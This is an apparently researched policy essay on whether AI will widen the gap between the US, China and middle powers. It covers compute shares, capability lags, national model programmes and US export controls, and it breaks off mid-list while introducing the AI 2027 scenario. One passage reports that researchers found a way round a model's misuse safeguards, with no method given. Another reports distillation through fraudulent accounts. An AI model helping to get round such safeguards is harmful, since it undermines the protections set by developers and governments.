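# Will AI widen the power gap between the great powers and other states?

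## How wide the gap is and how to measure it

Modern artificial intelligence (AI) needs very large numbers of specialised chips, and American and Chinese companies own most of them. The United States and China are the great powers of the field because they produce nearly all frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Other states mostly rent, buy or download what American and Chinese developers make. Many of these states, including the UK, France, Japan, South Korea, India, Canada and the Gulf states, have considerable industrial, financial or diplomatic influence. Writers on the subject usually call them middle powers, but disagree about which states belong in the category. Smaller and poorer states have less to bargain with. Governments in both groups want to know whether AI will leave them even further behind the great powers.

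"The gap" can mean at least four things. The first is capacity to build models, which depends on chips, money and researchers. The second is capability, or how good the models available to a country's residents are, whoever made them. The third is control, or whether a foreign company or government can withdraw those models or the chips behind them. The fourth, which economists tend to mean, is how widely firms and public bodies use AI. The four can move in different directions. GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* (2026) points out that people in nearly 150 countries use AI, while the United States and China largely control the infrastructure it runs on. A country might use excellent models widely and still be unable to keep them if a supplier withdrew. Capacity and capability are easier to measure than the other two. The leaders are ahead by large multiples in capacity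 and by months in capability.

### Why scale may entrench the leaders

The case for a widening gap starts with the cost of training. Developers need computing capacity, or compute, both to train models and to run them, but they pay for a training run only once, whether the model serves a thousand people or a billion. That fixed cost keeps rising. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the compute used to train the most notable models has grown by a factor of about 4.1 a year since 2010. If current trends continue, the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 will contain two million chips, draw 9 gigawatts of power and cost $200 billion in hardware alone, well over twice what the UK spends on defence in a year.

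Revenue also matters, because a company with many paying customers can spread its fixed costs across them and spend the proceeds on more compute. Even China is far behind on revenue. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a running collection of estimates from a research organisation that tracks AI hardware and models, puts the combined AI revenue of China's six leading firms at about 10% of what the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic earn together.

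Money and chips then attract researchers. Dan Wang, writing in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* in November 2026, observes that Chinese researchers move to American labs for the compute and colleagues as well as the salaries. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, adds that a lab with more compute can run more AI researchers and more experiments at once, so compute increasingly turns into research speed as AI improves. Better models then bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips.

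Most of this seems right, but the argument shows only that being first is expensive. It doesn't show how much it would cost to get there six months later, which is the cost most other governments would face.

### Chips, money, models and people

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that, since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips that China makes itself. All other countries share the remaining 18%. Epoch relied mainly on customs records, which are useful here because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging. The American share is still rising, and reached 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report on the estimate, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but many of them are weaker models.

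The shares are different when compute is counted by owner. Analysts add up different chips in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI found that, by this measure, five American hyperscalers, or very large cloud companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle), owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts the combined share of all Chinese companies at just over 5%.

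The two Chinese figures differ partly because the counts stop at different dates, and partly because one counts chips by owner and the other by location. The 5% also excludes smuggled chips. Epoch separately estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025. The middle value, 660,000, would be roughly a third of China's total compute.

The distinction between where computing capacity is located and who owns it matters for middle powers. A Microsoft data centre in Sweden counts towards Sweden's share when capacity is measured by location, and towards America's when it is measured by ownership. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) lists nine positions in the AI supply chain held by companies with headquarters in Switzerland, but only one hosted on Swiss territory. Vietnam's companies hold one position, while its territory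 hosts four, including chip assembly and testing. A government has legal jurisdiction over what is on its territory, but the owner usually decides who gets the capacity when it runs short. Liu and Turobov stress that neither location nor ownership amounts to government control. The owner may also not be the user. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their compute, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks only ownership.

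The ratio of US to Chinese compute depends on what is counted, so anyone quoting one ought to say what it includes. Wang puts US compute at roughly seven times China's, and Parrack puts it at nine times. Both are big gaps, as is the ratio of about fourteen that comes from comparing the five hyperscalers with all Chinese companies.

To keep its share of global AI computing capacity, a country also has to grow its own capacity as fast as the total. Global capacity has reached 17.1 million H100-equivalents after growing 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). At that pace, a country that added no chips for a year would lose about 70% of its share. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts growth in the compute sold each quarter somewhat lower, at about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. China also lags at the level of individual sites. *US dominates world's largest AI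 data centers* (Liang, 2026) reported in August that China has three of the world's 60 largest AI data centres. Epoch estimates that one Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the largest American site.

Private investment in AI is even more uneven. The previous year's edition of the AI Index reports that it reached $109.1 billion in the United States in 2024, compared with $9.3 billion in China and $4.5 billion in the UK. These figures exclude Chinese state funding, so they overstate how far China trails, and they predate most of the current building boom.

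The European Union is a rich bloc that has decided to respond, but its planned spending is still far below that of the US companies. Its gigafactory programme, a plan for several very large AI data centres, comes to about 30 billion euros (some $35 billion) over several years. Five US companies account for more than $700 billion of capital spending in 2026. The whole European programme equals about 5% of that, or about 1% a year if the money is spent evenly over five years. No plausible correction would close a gap of that size, although the comparison is a bit unfair to Europe: the American total includes things other than AI, some of it pays for data centres in Europe, and the gigafactories are only one part of European spending. The European Commission wants each site to hold roughly 100,000 advanced chips. Even if each chip matched four H100s, a site would have 8% of the computing power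 that Google alone held at the end of 2025.

China compares better on model counts, but other states do not. Stanford HAI counted 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and five from South Korea, four of them from LG's research arm. The UK, France and Canada had one each. These counts depend partly on judgement and convention. Epoch AI uses its judgement to decide which models are "notable", and a model's nationality can be a matter of convention. Epoch AI listed Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro as British and American in its October 2025 data, but as American only in its May 2026 data. The field is narrower still when models are weighted by training compute. Poleg, in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, finds that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated training compute of frontier models in Epoch's database.

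The figures on researchers fit the scale argument least well. The best-known count of where top researchers work, by the think tank MacroPolo, is getting old. It found that 42% of the top fifth of authors at a leading conference worked in the United States in 2022 and 28% in China, compared with 59% and 11% in 2019. Stanford HAI reports that the United States still has more AI talent than any other country, but that the number of AI researchers and developers moving there has dropped 89% since 2017, and 80% in the last year alone. Switzerland and Singapore have the most per head. If talent followed compute, arrivals in the United States should have risen sharply. Immigration policy may explain some of the fall, and the many researchers already there can sustain a lead for years, but this link in the loop looks weaker than the ones involving money.

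### DeepSeek and the price of following

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that grew out of a hedge fund, gave the scale argument its hardest public test. In December 2024 it released a model called V3 and reported a training cost of about $5.6 million, based on 2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. That covered the final training run, including the later stages that turn a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. DeepSeek said in its technical report that the figure excluded earlier research and trial runs. It also excluded salaries, data and the cost of buying the chips. A government that budgeted $5.6 million for a national V3 would be covering only the final training run.

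The next month DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. It rivalled OpenAI's o1 at about a thirtieth of the cost, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. DeepSeek also published the model's weights, its trained parameters, so that anyone with suitable hardware could download and run it. On 27 January 2025 Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, as investors wondered whether the world needed so many chips. R1 made it much harder to believe, as many people had, that the cost of training and American restrictions on chip exports would keep Chinese labs well behind. It also became easier to argue that a clever team in Paris or Bengaluru could build a similar model.

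Epoch's data partly support the revised view. Epoch estimates that Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took about eleven times as much training compute as DeepSeek's V3, and that the French developer Mistral's Mistral Large 2 took about six times as much. V3 scored higher than both on Epoch's index of general capability, so capability clearly depends on more than compute. But the investors' first inference was wrong, because labs with far more chips can use efficient methods too, and purchases of compute kept growing.

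### The lag in months

A more systematic measure is the capability lag, the time a group of models takes to reach a level that the frontier had already reached. Most estimates compare open-weight models, such as R1, which anyone can download, with closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's service. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score for each model. Using these scores, it put the average lag at three months in October 2025 and at four months for January to May 2026. The difference in scores grew from about 7 points to 8, which is roughly the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. These estimates are noisy. Kimi K2.6, the best open model of April 2026, scored 151.6, with an uncertainty range of 148 to 159.

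Catching up also seems to take relatively little compute. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, five months after GPT-5. It scored within two points of GPT-5 with about one eleventh of the estimated training compute. Epoch labels its GPT-5 estimate speculative, and neither figure includes the research that came before.

Later estimates of the lag are longer. Epoch AI found the best open-weight model about seven months behind in September 2026 on a visual test that involves assembling furniture, and six to seven months behind in October on cyber tasks. In November, Wang put American labs six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones overall, but this is one writer's summary judgement and cites no test. Because the tests differ, comparing these estimates with earlier ones doesn't establish that the lag has doubled in a year. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading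 Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, used the institute's own cyber tests throughout and found that the lag shrank from six to ten months for most of 2025 to four to seven months by mid-2026.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open and closed models, general index | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open and closed models, general index | 4 months |
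| UK AISI, mid-2026 | Open and closed models, cyber tests | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open and closed models, cyber index | 6–7 months |
| Freedom Frequency, November 2026 | Chinese and US labs, overall judgement | 6–9 months |

The shorter estimates may well understate the gap. When a test's questions are public, developers can train on them, deliberately or by accident, and a smaller lab that needs good publicity has more reason to do so. Across 17 benchmarks in 2026, open models were roughly eight to ten months behind on tests with private questions, but four to six months behind on tests with public ones. Some of that difference may come from how the tests are run, because testers who want to keep their questions secret often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose copies sometimes perform a little worse than the original. Even so, the private tests probably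 better reflect how the models would perform on a ministry's or a bank's own work.

All of these figures measure how long open models took to match earlier frontier models, so they can't show how long it will take to match today's. The UK institute makes this point about two closed models from April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which brought some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it had seen. Its estimate of four to seven months is based on comparisons with models from before those jumps.

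### Kimi K3 and distillation

The size of the gap can depend heavily on the task, as Moonshot's Kimi K3 (July 2026) shows. On Moonshot's own benchmarks, K3 generally beat GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 and trailed only the newest American models (Krywko 2026, *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*). UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, then tested its hacking ability. In one test, models had to build working attacks using 41 known flaws in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser. K3 scored 32.2%, while the leading US models averaged 76.2% (Shen 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The American models achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice on the target, in 20 of the 41 cases on average, and K3 never did. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average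 and the best American models reached step 28.5 (UK AISI and CAISI 2026, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*).

That is a wide gap, but the test was preliminary and covered a narrow subject. The institutes also switched off the American models' safeguards, so the 76.2% applies to systems that an ordinary foreign customer can't get. Future comparisons will be even harder to interpret, because a low cyber score may now reflect a developer's choice as much as a limit on what it can build. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reported in October that Moonshot says it deliberately reduced the hacking ability of K3's successor.

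Scale also limited how many customers Moonshot could serve. Three days after launching K3, it stopped taking new subscriptions because it lacked the compute. It got around the shortage by releasing the weights, so that companies with spare chips could host the model themselves. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Krywko that this unlocks compute other people have paid for. A developer with little compute can reach a large market this way, but it gives up some of the revenue that would have funded its next model.

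Part of the followers' speed may come from distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. This lets a developer skip much of the leader's trial and error. In February 2026, Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese developer, MiniMax, had used some 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Outsiders can't easily judge how much this data contributed to the finished models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises distillation as a possible reason for K3's weak cyber results. This is plausible because a model that refuses to write attacks produces no examples of them to train on. If distillation accounts for much of the followers' speed, the lag can't fall below some minimum, since a follower has to wait for the leader to release a model. The leader could also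 lengthen the lag by restricting access to its models more tightly.

### What a short lag means outside China

In nearly all of this evidence, the fast follower is China, which has about 10% of the world's compute and made 30 notable models in 2025. Its lag is therefore not a good estimate of France's or Canada's. The few data points for developers in middle powers are less encouraging. Mistral Medium 3, released in May 2025, scored about the same on Epoch AI's index as OpenAI's o1-preview, released eight months earlier, and lower than a DeepSeek model from March 2025. The comparison is rough because Mistral Medium 3 was a mid-sized model, not an all-out attempt at the frontier.

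A short lag does show that middle powers can obtain good models. The Canadian or Kenyan government can expect to download a model close to today's frontier within about a year, provided that Chinese or American developers keep publishing weights and that it has the hardware to run them. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that even models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. Training a comparable model from scratch would take chips and experienced researchers, and most middle powers have far fewer of both than China does.

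## Whether to build national models and data centres

Governments were funding AI long before it needed chips on this scale. Canada published the first national AI strategy in March 2017 and committed C$125 million, largely for research institutes in Edmonton, Montreal and Toronto. China followed that July, and France, with 1.5 billion euros, in March 2018. China also set targets for its industry, but most of the early money went to research and talent because governments hoped companies would form around the researchers. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, governments turned to chips, data centres and models. They call this aim sovereign AI, which Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) describes as the ability to influence, develop and deploy AI in line with national interests. In practice, a state tries to control some of the chips, data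 centres, data or models it depends on. Chatham House considers full self-sufficiency impossible even for the United States and China.

Canada's history helps explain the change. CIFAR, a research organisation that gets much of its money from Canadian governments, backed Geoffrey Hinton's work on neural networks from 2004, when few others would. Hinton and two students sold their start-up to Google in 2013. A year later Google bought the British lab DeepMind for around $500 million, which Chatham House now counts as a major strategic loss for the UK. In 2024 Canada set aside C$2 billion for domestic compute, partly for fear that other countries would again collect the gains from Canadian research. More compute alone may not prevent that, since foreign companies can still buy the start-ups that use it. Chatham House therefore also wants governments to have the power to block such purchases.

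Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, is the best-known advocate of sovereign AI. He told a summit in Dubai in February 2024 that every country should produce its own intelligence, because its data records its language, culture and history, and others shouldn't process that data and sell back the results. Nvidia sells most of the chips a country would need to follow this advice, and in August 2025 it expected more than $20 billion of revenue from sovereign AI that financial year. Huang could still be right, but a country can adapt an open-weight model to its language and culture without training one from scratch. *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026) adds that a country with a national model still has a deeper dependence if the model relies on foreign chips.

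### What a government could build

A general-purpose national model is the most ambitious choice. It gives a country a fallback if foreign suppliers withdraw and keeps people who know how to train large models from moving abroad. South Korea's science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, fears that the gap between countries with and without frontier AI "could become far wider than it is today", as Nam (2026) reports in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*. But a national model will probably be worse than the models residents can already rent or download.

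A specialised model has a better chance of being the best in its field. Factories, hospitals and railways hold data that American labs don't have, and Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that American companies are less entrenched in robotics and industry than in office software. But China has a strong position in robotics. It accounted for 54% of the world's industrial-robot installations in 2024 and had about 4.5 times as many robots at work as Japan. Brookings concludes that middle powers can't win on price and should sell to buyers who care who controls the system, such as health services and the operators of power grids and ports.

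Hosting data centres suits countries with cheap energy, cold weather or spare capital. Chatham House thinks energy may give middle powers their strongest leverage, because energy shortages could hold back even the United States by 2030. But a foreign owner still controls the capacity.

Adapting open-weight models costs far less than building a national model, and these models trail the frontier by months. But a country that relies on them depends on others to keep releasing them. States could also pool money for facilities that none could afford alone, if they can agree on where to put them. Most governments mix these options, and South Korea is trying nearly all of them.

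### South Korea's competition

In June 2025 South Korea began a contest to build a national foundation model, meaning a large general model that others can adapt. The model was meant to reach at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. Five teams started with state-supplied chips, and the science ministry planned to concentrate support on fewer teams after each round. It dropped the teams led by Naver Cloud and NC AI in January 2026, then added a start-up, Motif Technologies, through an extra selection. In August it dropped Motif too, leaving LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage, as Lee (2026) reported in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*. The ministry now expects to name two finalists in February 2027.

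Motif's elimination was awkward because its model had the best benchmark score. Motif 3 got 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of many tests, against 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG. The ministry called it the strongest model from outside the United States and China. *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) reports that the index counted for only 25 of the 100 points, so Motif's 16-point lead over LG shrank to about four. Expert reviews and user tests made up another 60 points, and the ministry found Motif weaker on usability. This weighting makes sense if the aim is a model that Korean firms will use, but it fits less well with the 95% target.

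The government has since changed its mind about the scale it needs. Officials say that the preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos in April 2026 moved the competition into a different phase. They proposed a separate frontier programme worth 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion), to start in March 2027. Of this, 3.9 trillion won is for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion is for training data (Nam, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, 2026). By comparison, the three remaining teams in the contest were due to get about 1,000 Nvidia chips in the second half of 2026. The state would take shares in the new venture, and companies would have to match its money. The National Assembly passed a slightly enlarged 2027 budget on 2 December (The Korea Times, *National Assembly passes record 825 trillion won budget for 2027*, 2026).

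Even this programme aims to match the leading Chinese open models, not the American frontier. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) reports that Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University doubts the country needs both tracks, since firms and public bodies would choose the frontier model once it existed. The lawmaker Han Dong-hoon complains that American and Chinese models were already advancing when the government designed the contest.

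Still, four Korean developers produced internationally competitive models within about a year, with little public money by American standards. Most middle powers have achieved less. However, all the chips in the plan come from Nvidia.

### Japan's bet on robots

Japan has put its largest AI effort into a specialised model. Noetra, a company that began full-scale research in July 2026, is developing models for robots and industry. Sony, SoftBank, NEC and Honda are the core of its 44 investors, which also include the robot makers Fanuc and Yaskawa. The economy ministry has allocated it 387.3 billion yen ($2.4 billion) up to March 2027, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Japan to buy Nvidia Rubin chips to build an AI for robots* (2026). *Noetra’s CEO calls his robot AI startup a ‘last chance’ for Japan* (Stan, 2026) describes the whole venture as a $6 billion bet.

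The plan is slow. According to NEC's *Noetra Launches Full-Scale R&D for Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model* (2026), construction of a data centre with about 27,500 Nvidia Rubin chips is due to start in April 2027, and operations in June 2028. Until then, Noetra will use capacity from other Japanese providers. It expects a model that handles text, images, video and sound by fiscal 2028, and one that understands physical space around fiscal 2030, so there are no results to judge yet. Even if each Rubin chip did the work of ten H100s, the data centre would equal only about 1.6% of the world's existing AI compute.

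But Noetra doesn't need to match the frontier in everything. Its investors own factories and machines. Brookings points out that companies can train a shared model without letting raw data leave the plant, which makes it easier for competitors to cooperate. Many of the investors could also become customers. Hardware is again the weak point, because the United States has jurisdiction over Nvidia's exports.

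### France and the European Union

At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, President Emmanuel Macron announced 109 billion euros of investment in French AI, mostly private and much of it foreign. The European Commission promised to mobilise 200 billion euros across the EU, including 20 billion for gigafactories. Macron later said that "there is no such thing as happy vassalage", but France is building its flagship AI campus with Nvidia and MGX, an Abu Dhabi state fund.

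Investors may or may not spend the money counted in pledges of this kind. The Commission's gigafactory tender, opened on 30 July 2026, is more concrete. It invites bids for up to seven sites, with up to 10 billion euros from the EU and national governments and at least 20 billion from private investors. Brookings considers this a retreat from the original public commitment and doesn't expect the first sites to operate until about mid-2028.

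Mistral, the French developer that Europeans most often name as their champion, has moved in a similar direction. In September 2025 the Dutch company ASML, which makes machines for printing chips, led an investment that valued Mistral at 11.7 billion euros. Mistral still trains models, but it now also runs them for customers in European data centres and hosts other developers' models. Brookings notes Mistral's growing reliance on Nvidia's hardware and on Microsoft's financing and customers. The shift looks sensible for the company, since European customers will pay for local hosting even when the best model comes from elsewhere. But it is weaker evidence that one country can sustain a frontier developer.

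### The Gulf's exchange of energy for chips

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are richer in capital and energy than in researchers, and they have used both to get chips. The UAE was the first foreign partner in Stargate, OpenAI's programme of giant data centres. The partners plan one gigawatt of capacity for Stargate UAE, about seven times the power of Noetra's site. It is hard to separate what the UAE paid from wider deals, such as its promise in March 2025 to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. Saudi Arabia, which wants to be an AI superpower by 2030, set up a state-owned company, Humain, in May 2025. That November, the United States approved exports of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips, or their equivalent, to each of Humain and the Emirati company G42.

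Chatham House treats the UAE as proof that a country can align with a great power from a position of strength. The UAE gave up hopes of full independence in AI and got early access to American technology, but few other states have as much to offer in return.

The war between the United States and Iran, which began in February 2026, showed that data centres in the Gulf could be attacked, a risk that earlier plans had largely ignored. Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the UAE. Gupta calls these the first publicly confirmed military strikes on commercial AI infrastructure. In March Iran named 18 technology companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Google, as legitimate targets. The drones struck ordinary cloud sites, not the Stargate campus, and one war doesn't show that hosting in the Gulf is a mistake. But American ownership, which had helped to secure the chips, also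 made the buildings a target. A third country that rents Gulf capacity now needs a copy of its systems elsewhere.

### Smaller programmes and India's dispute

Other governments have spent less or spread their money differently. The budgets below aren't directly comparable because the British figure includes private commitments, while the others are mainly public money.

| Country | Budget | Result | Remaining dependence |
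|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Over £14bn of inward investment commitments after the AI Opportunities Action Plan | Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer with about 5,400 Nvidia chips | Nvidia chips; Google owns DeepMind |
| India | $1.25bn national strategy | Over 38,000 chips for shared use; language models from the start-up Sarvam AI | All the chips are foreign; Gupta puts 90% of India's AI compute on American servers |
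| Canada | C$2bn for compute (2024) | State support for Cohere, which sells models to businesses | Nvidia chips; the US firm CoreWeave runs the data centre for Cohere's subsidised compute |
| Singapore | S$70m for a regional language model (2023) | SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages | Recent versions adapt Alibaba's Qwen; Amazon supplies cloud services |
| Switzerland | At least 20m francs, plus time on a public supercomputer | Apertus (2025), a model with published weights, data and code | Nvidia chips |

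India has argued about this choice more openly than most countries. Nandan Nilekani, a co-founder of Infosys and the architect of India's digital identity system, said in 2024 that India should leave giant models to Silicon Valley and concentrate on using AI. Aravind Srinivas, the Indian-born chief executive of the AI search company Perplexity, replied in January 2025 that India needed to do both, because a country that never trains models won't learn how. The government sided with Srinivas and invited proposals for Indian foundation models that month. Nilekani has the better argument on cost, but Srinivas's point about skills applies even to a country that only wants to adapt other people's models well.

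### Why programmes fail

Brookings compares two European projects to explain why one succeeded and the other failed. Airbus was a company with its own balance sheet, responsibility for delivering aircraft, and binding orders from its first customers. Gaia-X, a project for a shared European data and cloud system, had a standards association, little capital, and no single party responsible for a product. After years of standards work and pilot projects, Europe still had no competitor to the large American cloud providers. The Airbus comparison makes national AI projects look a little more promising than they are, since an airliner sells for decades and a model can be out of date within a year.

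Scattered budgets are the most visible fault. EU members compete over where to put data centres and whose company should lead. Korean critics complained that their national contest slowed every firm by spreading chips over several of them at the start, according to 서 (2026), in *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*. Delay makes this worse, because Noetra's data centre and the first gigafactories should open around mid-2028, and by then Nvidia expects to sell newer chips than the ones Noetra has chosen.

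Pooling won't remove the dependence on Nvidia. Brookings suggests joint chip stockpiles and support for Japanese and Korean manufacturers, but admits these wouldn't close the gap in compute. They might keep essential services running through a dispute.

A lack of customers may be the most damaging fault, because a developer without steady revenue needs a new subsidy each time it replaces old chips. EU public bodies buy about 2 trillion euros of goods, services and works a year, 200 times the public money in the gigafactory tender. South Korea has started to use the state as a customer. Its science ministry planned to spend 250 billion won in 2027 on chatbots and other assistants that run on Korean models, with room for about 10 million users a day. That would test whether people want the models, which benchmarks don't measure.

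### Where the advisers disagree

Brookings proposes that Europe, Japan and South Korea share large training runs, compute and testing, and reserve a fixed share of their public purchasing for each other's suppliers. It would start with a small group around Noetra. It estimates the cost at several hundred billion dollars over several years, but concedes that the most plausible European and national instruments could supply only tens of billions. In *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, Liu (2026) also favours small partnerships that build on complementary strengths and do not aim for independence.

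Chatham House describes four routes and expects countries to choose different ones. A state can specialise in one part of the supply chain, as the Netherlands has with ASML, or align with a great power, as the UAE has. It can also share resources with neighbours, or hedge by using suppliers from several countries, as Japan and Singapore do. Each route has drawbacks. An aligned state has few options if its patron's priorities change, while a hedging state needs skilled staff to make rival systems work together.

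The Tony Blair Institute's *Open-source AI critical for middle powers’ global standing* (2026) calls national frontier models "a distraction for most governments", because the models would fall behind within months. It recommends spending on the open software, datasets, tests and standards that make a model useful. It supports this partly with an estimate that open-source code underpins 96% of American civil and military codebases. The estimate shows how widely people use open code, but not that contributing countries gained much influence.

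The sharpest disagreement is over large training runs. The institute's argument is strong if the aim is commercial, since few customers will pay for a model that is six months behind. Such a model could still be valuable as insurance, but a government can get much of the same insurance by downloading a good open-weight model, which nobody can then take back. A national model adds most if Chinese and American developers stop releasing open-weight models, or if the government needs to know exactly how its model was trained.

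The advice on buying AI also conflicts. Hedging works only if a government can switch suppliers easily, but Brookings wants long, binding commitments to coalition firms. A state could hedge on the AI its offices use and commit to coalition firms for its power grid, but it can't do both with the same contract. Brookings also warns that the dependence Chatham House's aligned states deliberately accept could lead to subordination. Brookings's own plan might anger Washington, which could respond with tighter conditions on chips.

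For most middle powers, the evidence favours adapting open models first and building only where they have unusual data, energy or a committed buyer. Japan qualifies because of its factories and the Gulf states because of their energy, though building in the Gulf carries the added risk of war. South Korea may have the companies to go further. Its 4.7 trillion won would pay for one serious attempt, but to stay near the frontier the government would also have to pay for the next model.

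## How to keep access to foreign chips and models

National AI programmes run on Nvidia chips, so governments that build AI depend on American export policy about as much as governments that rent it. Washington can withhold both the chips and the models that American companies run on them, and it has changed its policy on both since January 2025.

### Chips: from caps to deals

In its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips that sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close partners, including the UK, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, could buy almost freely. China, Russia and other states under American arms embargoes could buy nothing. The other 120 or so countries each faced a national cap of about 50,000 H100-equivalents through 2027, which a government could double by signing a security agreement with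 Washington. Poland, Switzerland, Israel, India and Singapore were in this middle tier, so membership of the EU or NATO didn't guarantee free access. Approved American cloud companies could exceed the national caps, but could put no more than 7% of their computing capacity in any one middle-tier country.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, two days before companies had to comply. It argued that the tiers would insult dozens of friendly countries. That July the president ordered officials to promote exports of complete American packages of chips, cloud services and models, hoping that countries would build on American systems instead of Chinese ones. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* argues that the American lead gives the United States only a short and probably shrinking time to shape how the technology spreads.

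The licence requirements remained after the caps ended, as the Gulf states' bargains for chips show. A state with less to offer in return may have been better off under the caps, because it at least knew how many chips it could expect.

In December 2025 the United States also launched Pax Silica, a group of countries that cooperate on supply chains for minerals, chips, data centres and models. Brookings counted 24 signatories by September 2026, including the EU, which joined in late June after France initially objected. Brookings thinks the group offers useful protection against Chinese pressure but is shaped by American interests in the contest with China.

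### The June 2026 cut-off

On 2 June 2026 Anthropic extended access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws, to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Many of them supply power, water, health care or communications. About 50 organisations had been using the model since April and had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* cites a Financial Times list that includes Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea, but no Gulf, African or Latin American state.

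A week later Anthropic released two versions of a newer model: Fable 5 for the public, with strong safeguards against misuse in hacking, and Mythos 5 for a few trusted partners, with fewer safeguards. On 12 June the US government ordered the company to bar all foreign nationals from both. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company couldn't check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Stanciuc (2026), in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*, reports that several accounts call this the first export control on specific AI models. The diffusion rule would have covered the weights of the largest closed models, but it never took effect.

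The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the method had exposed only routine abilities. Every model it tested could reproduce the one working attack in the report, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this finding, but if it is correct, the order kept allies from using an ability that a Chinese developer already offered.

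The US government restored access to Mythos 5 for some American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had already trained a new filter that blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless requests. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that the company no longer needed a licence and, according to Fortune (2026), wrote that the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for security risks and fix them, help write standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government. Anthropic says it also agreed to give the government earlier access to new models and a share of its compute for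 testing. None of these terms assures foreign customers of anything about the next model.

The controls did little damage because they lasted only 18 days and didn't cover Anthropic's older models, so a foreign bank or ministry could fall back on Opus 4.8. But Washington may have relented quickly partly because Americans had lost the models too, and future controls could spare them. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advises AI companies to consider whether they need controls that establish their users' nationality (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*). Once companies have these, a government can cut off foreigners while its own voters keep access.

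In the same month, the administration also stopped OpenAI from publicly releasing GPT-5.6, but later relented, according to *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026), an analysis from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank.

### The argument that only two states will matter

Some strategists expect much harsher restrictions. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the case in *Situational Awareness* (2024), and Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues turned a similar argument into a month-by-month scenario, *AI 2027* (2025). The reasoning runs as follows:

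1. More compute and better algorithms produce AI that can do an AI researcher's job, perhaps by 2027.
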